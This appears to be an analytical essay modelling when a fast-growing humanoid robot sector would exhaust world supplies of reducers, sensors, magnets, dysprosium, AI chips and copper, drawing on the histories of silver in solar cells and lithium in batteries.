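Solar power has grown much faster than in that scenario. The world installed nearly 600 gigawatts in 2024, and silicon panels make up about 98% of production, according to IEA PVPS (2026), the International Energy Agency's solar research programme. Silicon is plentiful, whereas some other types of panel need scarce indium or tellurium. Those shortages may have held the other types back, but the steep fall in the price of silicon panels could also explain why they dominate.

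Historical rates are a weak guide to how fast metal output could grow, because mining companies had no reason to expand by 20% a year when their customers wanted only 2% more. Silver and lithium are better tests because in each case one group of customers wanted much more.

### Silver in solar cells

Manufacturers print thin lines of silver paste on solar cells to collect the current. The paste makes up 10–20% of a cell's cost, according to pv magazine (2026). The figures below come from that article and two publications by the Silver Institute, an industry association: *World Silver Survey 2025* (2025) and *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026).

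| Year | Silver used in solar, tonnes | Share of world silver demand | Mine output, tonnes | Average price per ounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,500 | 8.2% | 28,000 | $17 |
| 2018 | 2,700 | 8.7% | 26,500 | $16 |
| 2020 | 2,600 | 8.9% | 24,400 | $21 |
| 2021 | 2,800 | 8.1% | 25,800 | $25 |
| 2022 | 3,700 | 9.2% | 26,100 | $22 |
| 2023 | 6,000 | 16.1% | 25,300 | $23 |
| 2024 | 6,100 | 17.0% | 25,500 | $28 |
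| 2025 | 5,800 | 16.5% | 26,300 | $40 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 4,700 | 13.6% | 26,300 | – |

Solar's share of silver demand doubled between 2021 and 2024, mostly in 2023. Installations were growing quickly, and manufacturers were also switching to a more efficient cell called TOPCon. Oxford Economics' *Silver, the Next Generation Metal* (2025) estimates that TOPCon cells need about 50% more silver than the previous standard type. Material use per unit can therefore rise when a product improves, as it would if humanoids got more complex hands.

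Silver producers barely responded to the new demand. They mined 6% less in 2025 than in 2016, although the price had more than doubled. In January 2026 the price briefly passed $121 an ounce, and the Silver Institute still expects no growth in mine output this year. Lead and zinc mines are the largest source of silver, and a higher silver price gives their owners only a modest reason to mine more lead and zinc.

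Solar companies could still get the silver they needed because other people bought less and vaults already held a lot of it. Between 2022 and 2024, solar's yearly use rose by about 2,500 tonnes, while purchases of coins and bars fell by 4,600 tonnes, partly for unrelated reasons. World demand exceeded supply every year from 2021 to 2025, and existing stocks covered the difference, but there are no comparable stocks of joint reducers or torque sensors.

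#### Less silver in every watt

The larger adjustment was a cut in the silver used in each solar cell. Chou's *From Volatility to Value* reports that TOPCon cells needed more than 25 milligrams of silver per watt in 2019 and only 9 milligrams by the end of 2024. That is a fall of about 18% a year, or a halving every 3.4 years. Across all cell types, the average has fallen by more than 90% since 2010.

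Estimates of silver use per watt differ. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026) gives about 12 milligrams for TOPCon cells and 17 for heterojunction cells, another efficient type. Dividing the silver solar companies used in 2024 by that year's installations gives an industry average of about 10 milligrams, which is closer to Chou's figure.

Manufacturers made these savings by printing narrower lines and removing the wider strips that collected current from them. They also used lasers to improve the contact between the silver and the silicon. Some makers of heterojunction cells have switched to a paste of silver-coated copper powder, which cuts silver use by 30–50% and makes the cell only slightly less efficient.

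Yearly solar installations rose more than fourfold between 2020 and 2025, while solar's silver use rose 2.3-fold, so silver per watt fell by at least 44%. At 2020 levels of silver per watt, solar companies would have needed at least 10,300 tonnes of silver in 2025, or 39% of mine output, instead of the 22% they used. Installations doubled twice in those five years, and the fall in silver per watt offset 0.8 of a doubling in silver demand.

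Savings in silver per watt have sometimes cancelled out all of the solar industry's growth. *Hubbert's theory and photovoltaics* (2017) notes that the industry used the same amount of silver in 2016 as in 2011, although it added about three times as much capacity. Willis (2026), in *ITRPV 2026*, reports that the industry's total silver use has fallen for the first time in several years, although it shipped as many panels as before. pv magazine reports a forecast that solar's silver use will drop by 19% in 2026, and pv magazine USA (2026) reports that the Silver Institute expects installations to keep rising. If both forecasts are right, silver per watt will fall by at least 19% in a year, close to the fall of more than 20% in 2024.

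In 2023, Hallam, Kim and colleagues warned in *The silver learning curve for photovoltaics and projected silver demand* that solar could need more than 20% of the world's silver supply by 2027. Solar's share reached 19.5% in 2024, three years before that date, and then began to fall. It may rise again, and IEA PVPS cites an estimate that solar's demand could peak at 44% of silver production.

#### From silver to copper

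Solar companies are also trying to replace silver altogether. *LONGi's alloy metallisation rollout charts technological route out of PV industry slump* (2026) reports that LONGi, a large Chinese manufacturer, has begun mass-producing a silver-free alloy contact at a scale of gigawatts a year, still a small part of the hundreds of gigawatts the industry installs. Casey (2026), in *Georgia Tech researchers use copper paste in TOPCon solar cells*, describes laboratory cells that use copper paste and turn up to 24.3% of sunlight into electricity. The main difficulty with copper is that it can oxidise and stop conducting.

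Solar companies could switch from silver to copper without creating a copper shortage. Replacing all the silver they used in 2025 with copper, gram for gram, would take 5,800 tonnes, less than 0.03% of the copper mined that year. A robot sector would gain as much from a substitution only if the replacement material were similarly abundant.

### Lithium in batteries

Lithium producers responded to rising demand by increasing output almost ninefold in ten years. Figures for the largest producing countries from IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute, imply that the world mined about 33,000 tonnes in 2015. By 2025 it was mining about 290,000 tonnes, according to the US Geological Survey summary by Jaskula (2026), *Lithium*. Output therefore grew 24% a year, doubling every 3.2 years.

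Lithium output grew much faster than the 14.7% record for the 32 metals, although over ten years rather than 18. It would match the record over 18 years even if it grew by less than 4% a year in the other eight.

Batteries now use 88% of the world's lithium, up from 87% in the previous year's summary, also called *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2025). In 2025 they used about 231,000 tonnes, seven times as much as the whole world produced in 2015. All other uses took about 32,000 tonnes, so batteries must account for at least 85% of the growth in consumption since 2015.

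In 2015, an analyst who calculated an absorption date for lithium from that year's supply would have correctly predicted that battery makers would soon need more than the world was then producing. But by the time they did, producers were supplying several times the 2015 amount. Battery makers kept expanding even as they came to buy almost all the lithium sold.

Lithium prices swung widely as supply grew. The average price of battery-grade lithium carbonate, adjusted for inflation, rose from $11,700 a tonne in 2021 to $63,700 in 2022, then fell to $39,000 in 2023, $11,800 in 2024 and $9,000 in 2025. Jaskula attributes the recent growth in output partly to the high prices of 2021 to early 2023. In 2025, three years after the price peak, output grew by 31% while consumption grew by 20%. By then, low prices had led some producers to cut output or postpone new projects, and prices started to rise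 again in the second half of the year.

Battery makers could tolerate a three-year delay between the price signal and the new supply because their demand less than doubled in that time. If a robot sector doubled every year, its demand would grow eightfold over the same three years.

Lithium production was easier to expand than silver production, partly because lithium is the main product of most mines that produce it, so high prices directly fund new mines. Reserves equal almost 130 years of current output, and exploration companies keep finding more. The lithium industry was also small, whereas multiplying copper output by the same factor would mean mining about 200 million tonnes a year.

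Even lithium producers may not keep up this pace. Mining Technology reports a forecast that output will grow by 8.2% a year from 2026 to 2035, which would double it in about nine years.

### What the same responses would do for robots

By the formula with growing supply, a sector that doubled every year would need supply to double or intensity to halve every year to keep its share of an input from rising. Lithium output took 3.2 years to double, and silver per watt in TOPCon cells took 3.4 years to halve. Even the 31% rise in lithium output in 2025 and the fall of more than 20% in silver per watt in 2024 were much too slow. China's output of robot reducers is growing faster, at 44% a year, but has not grown at that rate for long.

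The table applies these rates to an input whose supply ceiling is ten doublings above the sector's starting size. It shows how many times the sector could double before it needed the whole supply.

| Response | Sector doubles every year | Sector doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Supply grows 2.3% a year (median for metals) | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Supply grows 9% a year (95th percentile) | 11.4 | 13.3 |
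| Supply grows 14.7% a year (record for 18 years) | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Intensity falls as fast as silver in TOPCon cells | 14.2 | 24.4 |
| Supply grows as fast as lithium output | 14.6 | 26.8 |
| Both of the last two | 25.5 | never |

For a sector that doubles every year, either of the two fast responses adds between four and five doublings. A sector with both could grow indefinitely without needing the whole supply, as long as it doubled no faster than about every 20 months. But that combines the best results of two different industries. Solar companies made the largest savings in material, while silver mines barely increased their output.

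Yearly rates may understate how quickly a fast-growing sector could reduce its use of an input per unit, because engineers learn partly by making things. Hallam and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 20% for silver, meaning silver per watt falls by a fifth each time the industry's cumulative output doubles. In steady exponential growth, cumulative output doubles as often as yearly output does. If robots followed the same curve, each doubling of production would multiply demand for the input by about 1.6 instead of 2. The sector would then need the whole supply after 15 doublings instead of ten, whatever its growth rate.

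By then, however, each robot would contain 97% less of the input than at the start. Solar companies have come close to a cut that large in silver because a thinner line still carries current across a cell. A robot joint that uses a gearbox needs a whole one, so robot makers would have to find a different way to move the limb.

### Slower industries that people built

Solar installations doubled about every two and a half years between 2020 and 2025, and lithium output doubled about three times in a decade. The robot sector in these calculations doubles every year for five to 14 years. Neither industry has had to sustain such growth, so the rates in the table reflect much slower expansion.

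Solar companies also had a strong reason to use less silver, which made up a large part of a cell's cost. Magnets are such a small part of a humanoid's cost that robot makers would probably do little to reduce their use until the price had risen many times over. They would then have to redesign their motors during a shortage.

Human workers and engineers did nearly all the work in both industries, whereas a robot sector would have more labour every year. Robots could build lithium plants around the clock, and AI systems could test new cell designs faster than people do. Supply might then grow, and intensity fall, much faster than they have so far. The extra labour would help most with manufactured parts such as reducers and sensors, where the main task is to build more factories. It would help less with silver, because the amount of silver in lead ore limits how much can be extracted.

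## The dates for each input compared, and what moves them most

If robot production doubled every year, gear reducers would run short after about five years and copper after about 14. The table below multiplies the number of doublings for each input by five possible doubling times. It assumes that supply stays at its present level and that robot makers can buy all of it.

| Input | Ceiling, robots per year | Doublings from 16,000 | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
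|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 9.9 years | 14.9 years |
| Torque sensors and encoders | 1.25 million | 6.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 19.7 |
| Servo motors | 4.55 million | 8.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| Dysprosium | 43 million | 11.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 22.8 | 34.2 |
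| AI chips | 65 million | 12.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Rare-earth magnets | 70 million | 12.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 36.3 |
| Copper | 310 million | 14.2 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 28.5 | 42.7 |

The magnet ceiling is the middle of the range of 55 million to 90 million. The chip ceiling assumes 1 PFLOP/s of computing per robot, and the copper ceiling includes copper for the power supply and data centres.

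The one-year column is the central case. Three years is about the average doubling time for all types of robot today, according to Denain and Rivière.

### Why reducers come first and copper last

The order of the dates depends on how much of each input the world makes relative to how much a robot needs. Robot arms are a major market for reducers, but the world installs only about 600,000 arms a year, and each humanoid needs 22 reducers. Copper producers supply buildings, cars and power lines, so their output would be enough for 620 times as many robots as reducer output would.

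A longer doubling time delays every date by the same factor, which widens the gaps between the dates without changing this order. Reducers and copper are 9.3 doublings apart, which is 28 years for a sector that doubles every three years and 2.3 years for one that doubles every three months. In the slow case, a mining company that reacted to the reducer shortage could open a new copper mine before copper ran short. In the fast case, the sector would need the whole supply of everything in the table within four years. If growth accelerated, the gaps would shrink further.

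The order could change if one of the ceilings is wrong. Dysprosium, chips and magnets are less than one doubling apart, so nobody can say with confidence which of them would run short first. The date for chips could move the most, because it depends on how much computing power each robot needs. If a robot needed only 0.1 PFLOP/s, chips would last for 15.3 doublings, longer than copper would. If it needed 24 PFLOP/s, about the most that a robot's owner could afford at present prices, chips would run short after 7.4 doublings, before servo motors did.

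The order could also change if some supplies grew faster than others. If robot production doubled every year while chip output grew by 50% a year and copper output by 2.4%, the sector would need the world's whole copper supply long before it needed the whole chip supply.

### If supply grows by 9% a year

Kavlak and colleagues treat 9% a year as the upper end of ordinary growth in a metal's output. In the formula for the absorption date, this is a continuous rate *g* of ln 1.09, or 0.0862. With fixed supply the wait is ln(*S*/*iP*) / *r*, and with growing supply it is ln(*S*/*iP*) / (*r* − *g*). Dividing the second by the first gives

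wait with growing supply / wait with fixed supply = *r* / (*r* − *g*)

The logarithm cancels out, so the wait lengthens by the same percentage for every input.

| Doubling time | *r* | *r* − *g* | How much longer the wait is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.773 | 2.686 | 3% |
| 6 months | 1.386 | 1.300 | 7% |
| 1 year | 0.693 | 0.607 | 14% |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 0.260 | 33% |
| 3 years | 0.231 | 0.145 | 59% |
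| 8 years | 0.0866 | 0.0005 | about 186 times as long |

For magnets, this growth in supply moves the date from 12.1 to 13.8 years if robot production doubles every year, and from 36 to 58 years if it doubles every three years.

For a sector that doubled every eight years, the formula puts the reducer shortage about 7,400 years away, which only means that demand would grow barely faster than supply. Production of robot arms takes slightly longer to double, at 98 months. At that rate demand would grow more slowly than supply, and the arms would never need all the reducers.

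### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption from a baseline of a one-year doubling time and fixed supply. The rows are ordered from the largest effect on the copper date to the smallest.

| Change | Reducers (5.0 years) | Magnets (12.1 years) | Copper (14.2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of two years | 5.0 years later | 12.1 years later | 14.2 years later |
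| Doubling time of six months | 2.5 years earlier | 6.0 years earlier | 7.1 years earlier |
| Each robot needs ten times as much | 3.3 years earlier | 3.3 years earlier | 3.3 years earlier |
| Each robot needs a tenth as much | 3.3 years later | 3.3 years later | 3.3 years later |
| Production starts ten times larger | 3.3 years earlier | 3.3 years earlier | 3.3 years earlier |
| Robot makers can buy only 10% of supply | 3.3 years earlier | 3.3 years earlier | 3.3 years earlier |
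| Supply grows by 9% a year | 0.7 years later | 1.7 years later | 2.0 years later |
| Each robot needs twice as much | 1.0 year earlier | 1.0 year earlier | 1.0 year earlier |
| Each robot needs half as much | 1.0 year later | 1.0 year later | 1.0 year later |

A twofold change in the doubling time moves the dates for copper and magnets further than a tenfold change in anything else. The ranking is less clear for reducers, because the sector doubles only five times before they run short. Halving the doubling time brings that shortage forward by 2.5 years, which is less than the shift from a tenfold change in the number of reducers per robot.

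The shortage would come three doublings earlier if each robot needed twice as much of an input as expected, world output of that input were half the estimate, and robot production started at twice the assumed level. But such errors would often partly cancel. If the three were independent and each was typically a factor of two in either direction, the combined error would typically be about 1.7 doublings.

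The same pattern appears in a simple model in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. In the model, investors put a fixed share of the economy's output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total production doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of output, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only seven years because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of the amount invested. How fast the automated sector can reproduce itself has a much stronger effect.

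### How much the disputes over intensity matter

The estimates of how much of each input a robot needs vary by very different factors.

| Quantity | Range of estimates | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Copper per robot, including what supports it | 74 to 130 kg | 0.8 doublings |
| Magnets per robot | 2 to 4.5 kg | 1.2 doublings |
| Reducers per robot | 22 to about 125 | 2.5 doublings |
| Computing per robot | 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s | 13.3 doublings |

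Most of these disputes have little effect on the dates. Even with an exact count of the magnets in every robot on sale, the date could be anywhere from six to 24 years away, because the doubling time could be anything from six months to two years.

Computing is the exception, because its range covers more doublings than the sector would need to use the whole world supply of chips in the central case. Excluding robots that would be too expensive to run narrows the range to about 11 doublings. With a one-year doubling time, the chip date could then be from seven to almost 19 years away. Better measurements of how much computing a useful robot needs would therefore improve the estimates of these dates far more than better measurements of magnets or copper.

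Most other uncertainties about chips are small by comparison. Epoch AI considers delays of three or six months between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, these delays lower the number of robots the chips can run in a given year by 0.3 to 0.7 doublings.

### One scenario from the first shortage to the last

In practice, suppliers would expand while the robot sector grew, and a shortage of one input would slow the sector's demand for all the others. The following scenario includes both effects. Robot production starts at 16,000 a year and doubles every year until it needs the whole supply of some input. From then on, it can grow only as fast as that input's supply. The amount of each input per robot stays the same.

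| Input | Ceiling at the start | Growth of supply per year | Basis for the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducers | 500,000 | 44% | China's output of robot reducers in 2026 |
| Sensors, encoders and screws | 1.25 million or more | 44% | assumed to match reducers |
| Dysprosium | 43 million | 9% | upper end of ordinary growth for metals |
| AI chips | 65 million | 50% | slower than the present rate |
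| Rare-earth magnets | 70 million | 9% | upper end of ordinary growth for metals |
| Copper | 310 million | 2.4% | average since 2010 |

At the rate for reducers, output grows about sixfold in five years, which is between Denain and Rivière's estimates for existing expansion plans and for a demand shock.

To find when one limit takes over from another, set the two growing ceilings equal. For example, the dysprosium ceiling becomes the lower one when

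500,000 × 1.44^*t* = 43 million × 1.09^*t*

The solution is *t* = ln(86) / (ln 1.44 − ln 1.09), or 16.0 years.

| Years from the start | What limits growth | Robots per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10.5 | no shortage yet | 16,000 to 23 million | 1 year |
| 10.5 to 16.0 | reducers | 23 million to 171 million | 1.9 years |
| 16.0 to 31.6 | dysprosium | 171 million to 656 million | 8 years |
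| after 31.6 | copper | more than 656 million | 29 years |

Growth in reducer output delays the first shortage from 5.0 to 10.5 years. The sector is then less than five doublings from the copper limit, but it takes another 21 years to get there. With fixed supply and no earlier shortages, it would have reached its copper limit after 14 years. Some of the delay comes from growth in mine output, which more than doubles and so raises the limit, but most comes from the shortages of reducers and dysprosium.

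This sequence holds only if the output of torque sensors and encoders grows by at least about 32% a year. If it grew more slowly, they would run short before reducers did. If it grew by 24% a year, as lithium output did over the past decade, the first shortage would come after about nine years, when the sector was making roughly 9 million robots a year.

Chips never limit growth in this scenario. But if each robot needed as much as 10 PFLOP/s and chip output grew by only 20% a year, chips would become the limit after 14 years, two years before dysprosium.

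Assembly plants would probably not be the main obstacle either. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory could make 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars. At 23 million robots a year, the sector would need about 250 million square feet, the size of about 46 of Tesla's Texas factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which would take around 900 million square feet at 0.1 cars per square foot. By year 16 the robot sector would need about twice that much space, though it would have had many years to build it.

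#### What changes the sequence

Once the first shortage begins, the sector's initial doubling time no longer affects the later dates. If production doubled every six months instead of every year, the reducer shortage would begin after 3.4 years instead of 10.5. The sector would then be making only 1.7 million robots a year. Reducer output would limit production from that point, and the sector would still reach its dysprosium limit after 16 years. If production doubled only every two years, reducer makers would keep up with demand, and the first shortage would be of dysprosium, after about 30 years.

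Competition from other buyers has a similar effect. If robot makers could buy only a tenth of each input, the reducer shortage would begin seven years earlier, after 3.5 years. Dysprosium and copper would each become the limiting input in the same year as before, but the sector would be making only a tenth as many robots.

Faster growth in the supply of the scarce metals would make a large difference later on. If the supply of dysprosium and magnets grew at lithium's 24% a year, neither would limit the sector before copper did. Copper would become the limit after about 19 years, when the sector was making 485 million robots a year. In the original scenario, the sector would take 28 years to reach that output.

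#### Comparison with Binder's model

Binder's model of the transition to an automated economy, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, gives much faster growth than the scenario above. With factories staffed around the clock, more than 20 million robots are at work around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. In the scenario above, the number in use passes 20 million after almost ten years and 200 million after about 14, ignoring robots that wear out.

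Part of the difference arises because Binder's model starts when AI can already do all human work and an entire economy immediately begins investing in growth. Going from 16,000 robots in use to 20 million in four years would take 10.3 doublings of less than five months each. Companies may also have built many more robots by the time such AI arrives, which would leave fewer doublings.

The rest of the difference comes largely from what each calculation can show. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates what robot makers buy by combining the purchases of four existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. The model in the second part groups the American economy into only 71 sectors. Precision reducers are a tiny part of the machinery sector, and the model treats all of that sector's capacity as available to robot makers,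 including factories that cannot make reducers. The model therefore cannot show a shortage of reducers. Electricity supply is the slowest of its essential sectors to expand.

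## Whether exponential growth stops when an input runs short

On the absorption date, the robot sector's demand for an input equals everything the world produces. The sector cannot build robots without parts, so it seems that exponential growth must end there. That argument has four premises:

- Each robot needs a fixed amount of the input.
- World output of the input cannot grow as fast as the sector.
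- The sector cannot make the input itself.
- Other buyers give up all of the input they now use.

The premise that other buyers keep none of the input lets the sector grow for longer than it could if they kept some. The other three premises must all be true for growth to end at all.

### If all the premises hold

Suppose gear reducers run short and their output does not grow. Robot production doubles every year until it reaches 500,000 humanoids a year, then stays there. If each robot lasts exactly five years, the number in use is the number built in the previous five years.

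| Years after the absorption date | Robots in use | Growth over the year | Robots in use if doubling had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 million | – | 0.70 million |
| 1 | 1.18 million | 68% | 1.4 million |
| 2 | 1.63 million | 39% | 2.8 million |
| 3 | 2.04 million | 25% | 5.6 million |
| 4 | 2.36 million | 16% | 11 million |
| 5 | 2.50 million | 6% | 22 million |

The number of robots in use rises quickly at first because the sector built few robots five years earlier, so few wear out. After five years, the sector scraps 500,000 robots a year, as many as it builds, and the number in use levels off at 2.5 million, which is yearly production times lifetime. If robots lasted ten years, it would level off at 5 million.

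The number of robots levels off only if the input is lost when a robot wears out. If the sector could recover all the copper from old robots, for example, it could use all newly mined copper for additional robots, and their number would keep rising by the same amount every year.

Robot production stays flat only if the supply of the scarce input does. If reducer output grew by 9% a year, robot production would also grow by 9% a year and double about every eight years. That is still exponential growth, but much slower than when the sector doubled every year.

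### What other buyers would give up

Denain and Rivière point out that the other markets for robot components "won't simply disappear". One of these markets is robot arms, which typically have about six joints with a reducer in each, so the 600,000 arms installed in 2025 probably took about 3.6 million of the world's 17 million reducers. Many of those arms make cars and electronics, and some help to make robots. If humanoid makers took the reducers meant for such arms, they would slow factories that the robot sector needs.

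If other buyers kept nine-tenths of the reducers and supply did not grow, humanoid production would level off at 50,000 a year, a tenth of what the whole supply would allow.

High prices would lead some buyers to give up their share and would also fund new factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives an example from data centres. The three largest makers of gas turbines expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines that can generate 100 gigawatts, and they invest about $5 billion a year. If data-centre companies paid double for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. The data-centre companies could afford this because power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost.

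The same reasoning applies to gears. At the Chinese maker Laifual's average cost of about $50 each, the 22 reducers in a humanoid cost $1,100. If robot makers paid $1,100 more per robot, then at the ceiling of 500,000 robots a year, gear makers would receive an extra $550 million a year. Fulin's planned factory for 2 million robot joints a year costs less than $40 million, so the extra money could pay for about 14 such factories. At 30 joints per robot, they would make enough joints for roughly 900,000 more humanoids a year, if they could make or buy the gears and get the machine tools they need.

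### How easily robot makers can replace the input

If designers can use something else instead, each robot no longer needs a fixed amount of the input. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much a producer can make from given amounts of its inputs. Let *Y* be the number of robots built per year, *M* the supply of the scarce input and *K* the supply of everything else, and set all three to 1 on the absorption date. A standard formula is

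*Y* = [*sM*^*ρ* + (1 − *s*)*K*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *s* is the scarce input's share of the robot's cost on that date. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the scarce input's price rises by 1% relative to the other inputs, producers use about *σ*% less of it relative to them. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same function to labour and capital to estimate how far factories would replace machinery with cheap robot labour.

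When *σ* is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and robot production equals whichever of *M* and *K* is smaller. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *M*^*s* × *K*^(1 − *s*). The table shows the factor by which robot production grows as everything else doubles, with the scarce input held fixed and its cost share set at 5%.

| *σ* | After 1 doubling | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings | Upper limit |
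|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 12.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 27 | 724 | none |
| 2 | 1.9 | 29 | 927 | none |

Production eventually levels off if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, though even a little substitution can delay this for several doublings. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, production never levels off, and at exactly 1 the sector would lose only a twentieth of its growth rate.

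The elasticity also determines how much the sector would spend on the scarce input. If the elasticity is 0.5, the input's share of the cost rises from 5% to 63% after five doublings and 98% after ten. If it is 1, the share stays at 5%.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, uses spending in this way in a discussion below the note. He argues that if raw materials put a hard cap on the economy, people would spend all its output on getting more, but they have spent only a minority of it on raw materials for at least the past few hundred years. He accepts that the elasticity for raw materials is probably below 1, but he expects a growing economy to use its output to obtain more of them.

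The elasticity for a robot part depends on how much time designers have. Robots built this month need the gears they were designed to use, so *σ* is close to zero. Over a year or two, makers could switch to large motors with little gearing, fit grippers instead of hands or put some robots on wheels. Denain and Rivière think that making more than 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would probably require both "austere designs" and unusually fast growth in reducer output.

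Replacing one scarce input may only lead to a shortage of another. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. When they stop automating further tasks in their model, productivity growth falls sharply, even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do. A robot sector that solved its gear shortage would similarly face a shortage of torque sensors soon afterwards.

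#### Land in the Industrial Revolution

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's economy overcame a scarcity of land by relying more on other inputs. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a 2025 paper in which the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson fitted a growth model to centuries of British data. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly from 1750. Land rents would have soared if production had still depended on land as much as before, but they stayed almost flat.

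The likely explanation is that steam power let people use coal in place of farmland and the fuel that grew on it. Growth accelerated sharply at about the same time. According to the essay, however, a shortage of land had held back Britain's growing cities and early industries from 1600 until about 1800. Even a shortage that is eventually solved by a substitute can last for generations if nobody has invented the substitute yet.

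Robot makers already know several substitutes for gears and magnets, so they would mainly need time to redesign their products. Forethought argues that in the very long run, robots might not need scarce materials. The human body is made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, which shows that a capable body does not need much neodymium or copper. Forethought acknowledges that resources could still limit growth before engineers can build such robots.

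### When the sector makes the input itself

According to AgriTechTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), robot companies have so far developed most humanoid components in-house because they needed small, light parts that produce a lot of torque, but they are likely to buy more standard parts as designs become more alike. If gears ran short, companies with this experience could start making their own, although they would still need steel, bearings and grinding machines from elsewhere.

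A sector that makes one of its own inputs can grow only as fast as it can expand production of that input. One commenter on Forethought's note applies this to energy. A review of published studies found that solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them. The commenter concludes that a sector powered by solar panels could not double in less than a year.

That limit is slightly too strict, because new panels can help power the factories that make more panels before the year is over. With no delays, the panels could double in about eight months if the payback time were one year, and in 2.8 years if it were four. Another commenter replies that no physical law prevents much shorter payback times, since some plants double their mass within days. A young sector could run on the existing power supply, so this limit would matter only once the sector had grown large.

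### Mines that take years to open

The time it takes to open a mine is the strongest reason to doubt that supply will keep up with the sector. A commenter on Forethought's note argues that cheap robot labour would make raw materials scarce and expensive. Exploration and feasibility studies for a new mine take more than a decade, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction 2.6 years. The commenter accepts that companies could develop more deposits, but thinks this would take much longer than the doubling times Forethought discusses.

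Davidson asks how much of the delay comes from bureaucracy, and how much faster the work would go if robots did it day and night with ten times the budget. He argues that slow construction need not limit growth. If a mine takes three years to build, the sector can still double its robots every year, as long as it builds enough mines in parallel to have eight times as many after three years. More of the robots would have to work on mines, but he thinks this would be feasible because mines cost much less than other physical capital.

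How much more the sector would spend on mines depends on how long they take to build. Suppose a sector doubling every year would spend 4% of its output on new mines if they could open immediately. If each mine takes *L* years to build and the sector spreads the cost evenly over that time, its spending rises by a factor of (2^*L* − 1) / (*L* × ln 2), because it is paying for the mines it will need when it is much larger.

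| Time to open a mine | Capacity under construction, relative to mines in operation | Share of output spent on new mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 time | 6% |
| 3 years | 7 times | 13% |
| 4.4 years | 20 times | 26% |
| 7 years | 127 times | more than all of it |
| 14.4 years | about 22,000 times | impossible |

Davidson's reply therefore holds if a mine takes three years, but not for the whole process the commenter describes, which takes at least 14.4 years. The three-year case requires that companies have already found and studied enough deposits. Governments would have to let them open many mines at the same time, and robots would have to be able to do most of the work. The makers of drills, trucks and crushing equipment would also have to expand enough to supply those mines.

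Companies would also have to start work on a mine that takes three years to develop when the robot sector uses only an eighth of world supply, if the mine is to open on the absorption date. After that, new mines would have to open continuously, because if they all opened together every three years, demand just before each opening would be almost eight times supply.

The same commenter doubts that companies could finance so many mines, because interest rates would soar if AI made other investments very profitable. Davidson agrees that this would raise costs, but replies that the sector would have enormous revenues and could build cheaper, shorter-lived mines.

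Delays would do much more damage if they affected all the sector's capital. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple model in which each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, which start working after *L* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

With *a* at 1, capital doubles in about eight months if there is no delay and in two years if the delay is three years. Doubling *a* would double the growth rate without a delay but raise it by only 36% with a three-year delay, so making robots more productive would be a poor way to make up for long construction times.

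Davidson also argues that raw materials have not stopped economic growth before, and that a faster-growing economy would have more workers and machines to collect them. Another commenter replies that for most of history, humans lived at the limit of what the land could support. The commenter estimates that the economy has grown 10,000- to 100,000-fold in the past 10,000 years. Given that record, the commenter would be surprised if resources stopped the next tenfold increase, but not particularly surprised if they stopped growth somewhere in the next thousandfold, although the commenter puts the chance of that below 50%.

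That record is better evidence of how large an economy can become than of how fast it can grow. None of the 32 metals in the survey by Kavlak and colleagues came close to doubling its output every year.

### What depletion does to growth in Binder's model

Binder tests the effect of poorer deposits by raising the amount of capital that mines and wells need for each unit of output. With all labour automated and factories staffed around the clock, his model economy grows at 0.79 a year before any such increase. These are the growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion* when one group of resources becomes harder to extract:

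| Capital needed per unit of output | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores | Oil and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 5 times | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 20 times | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

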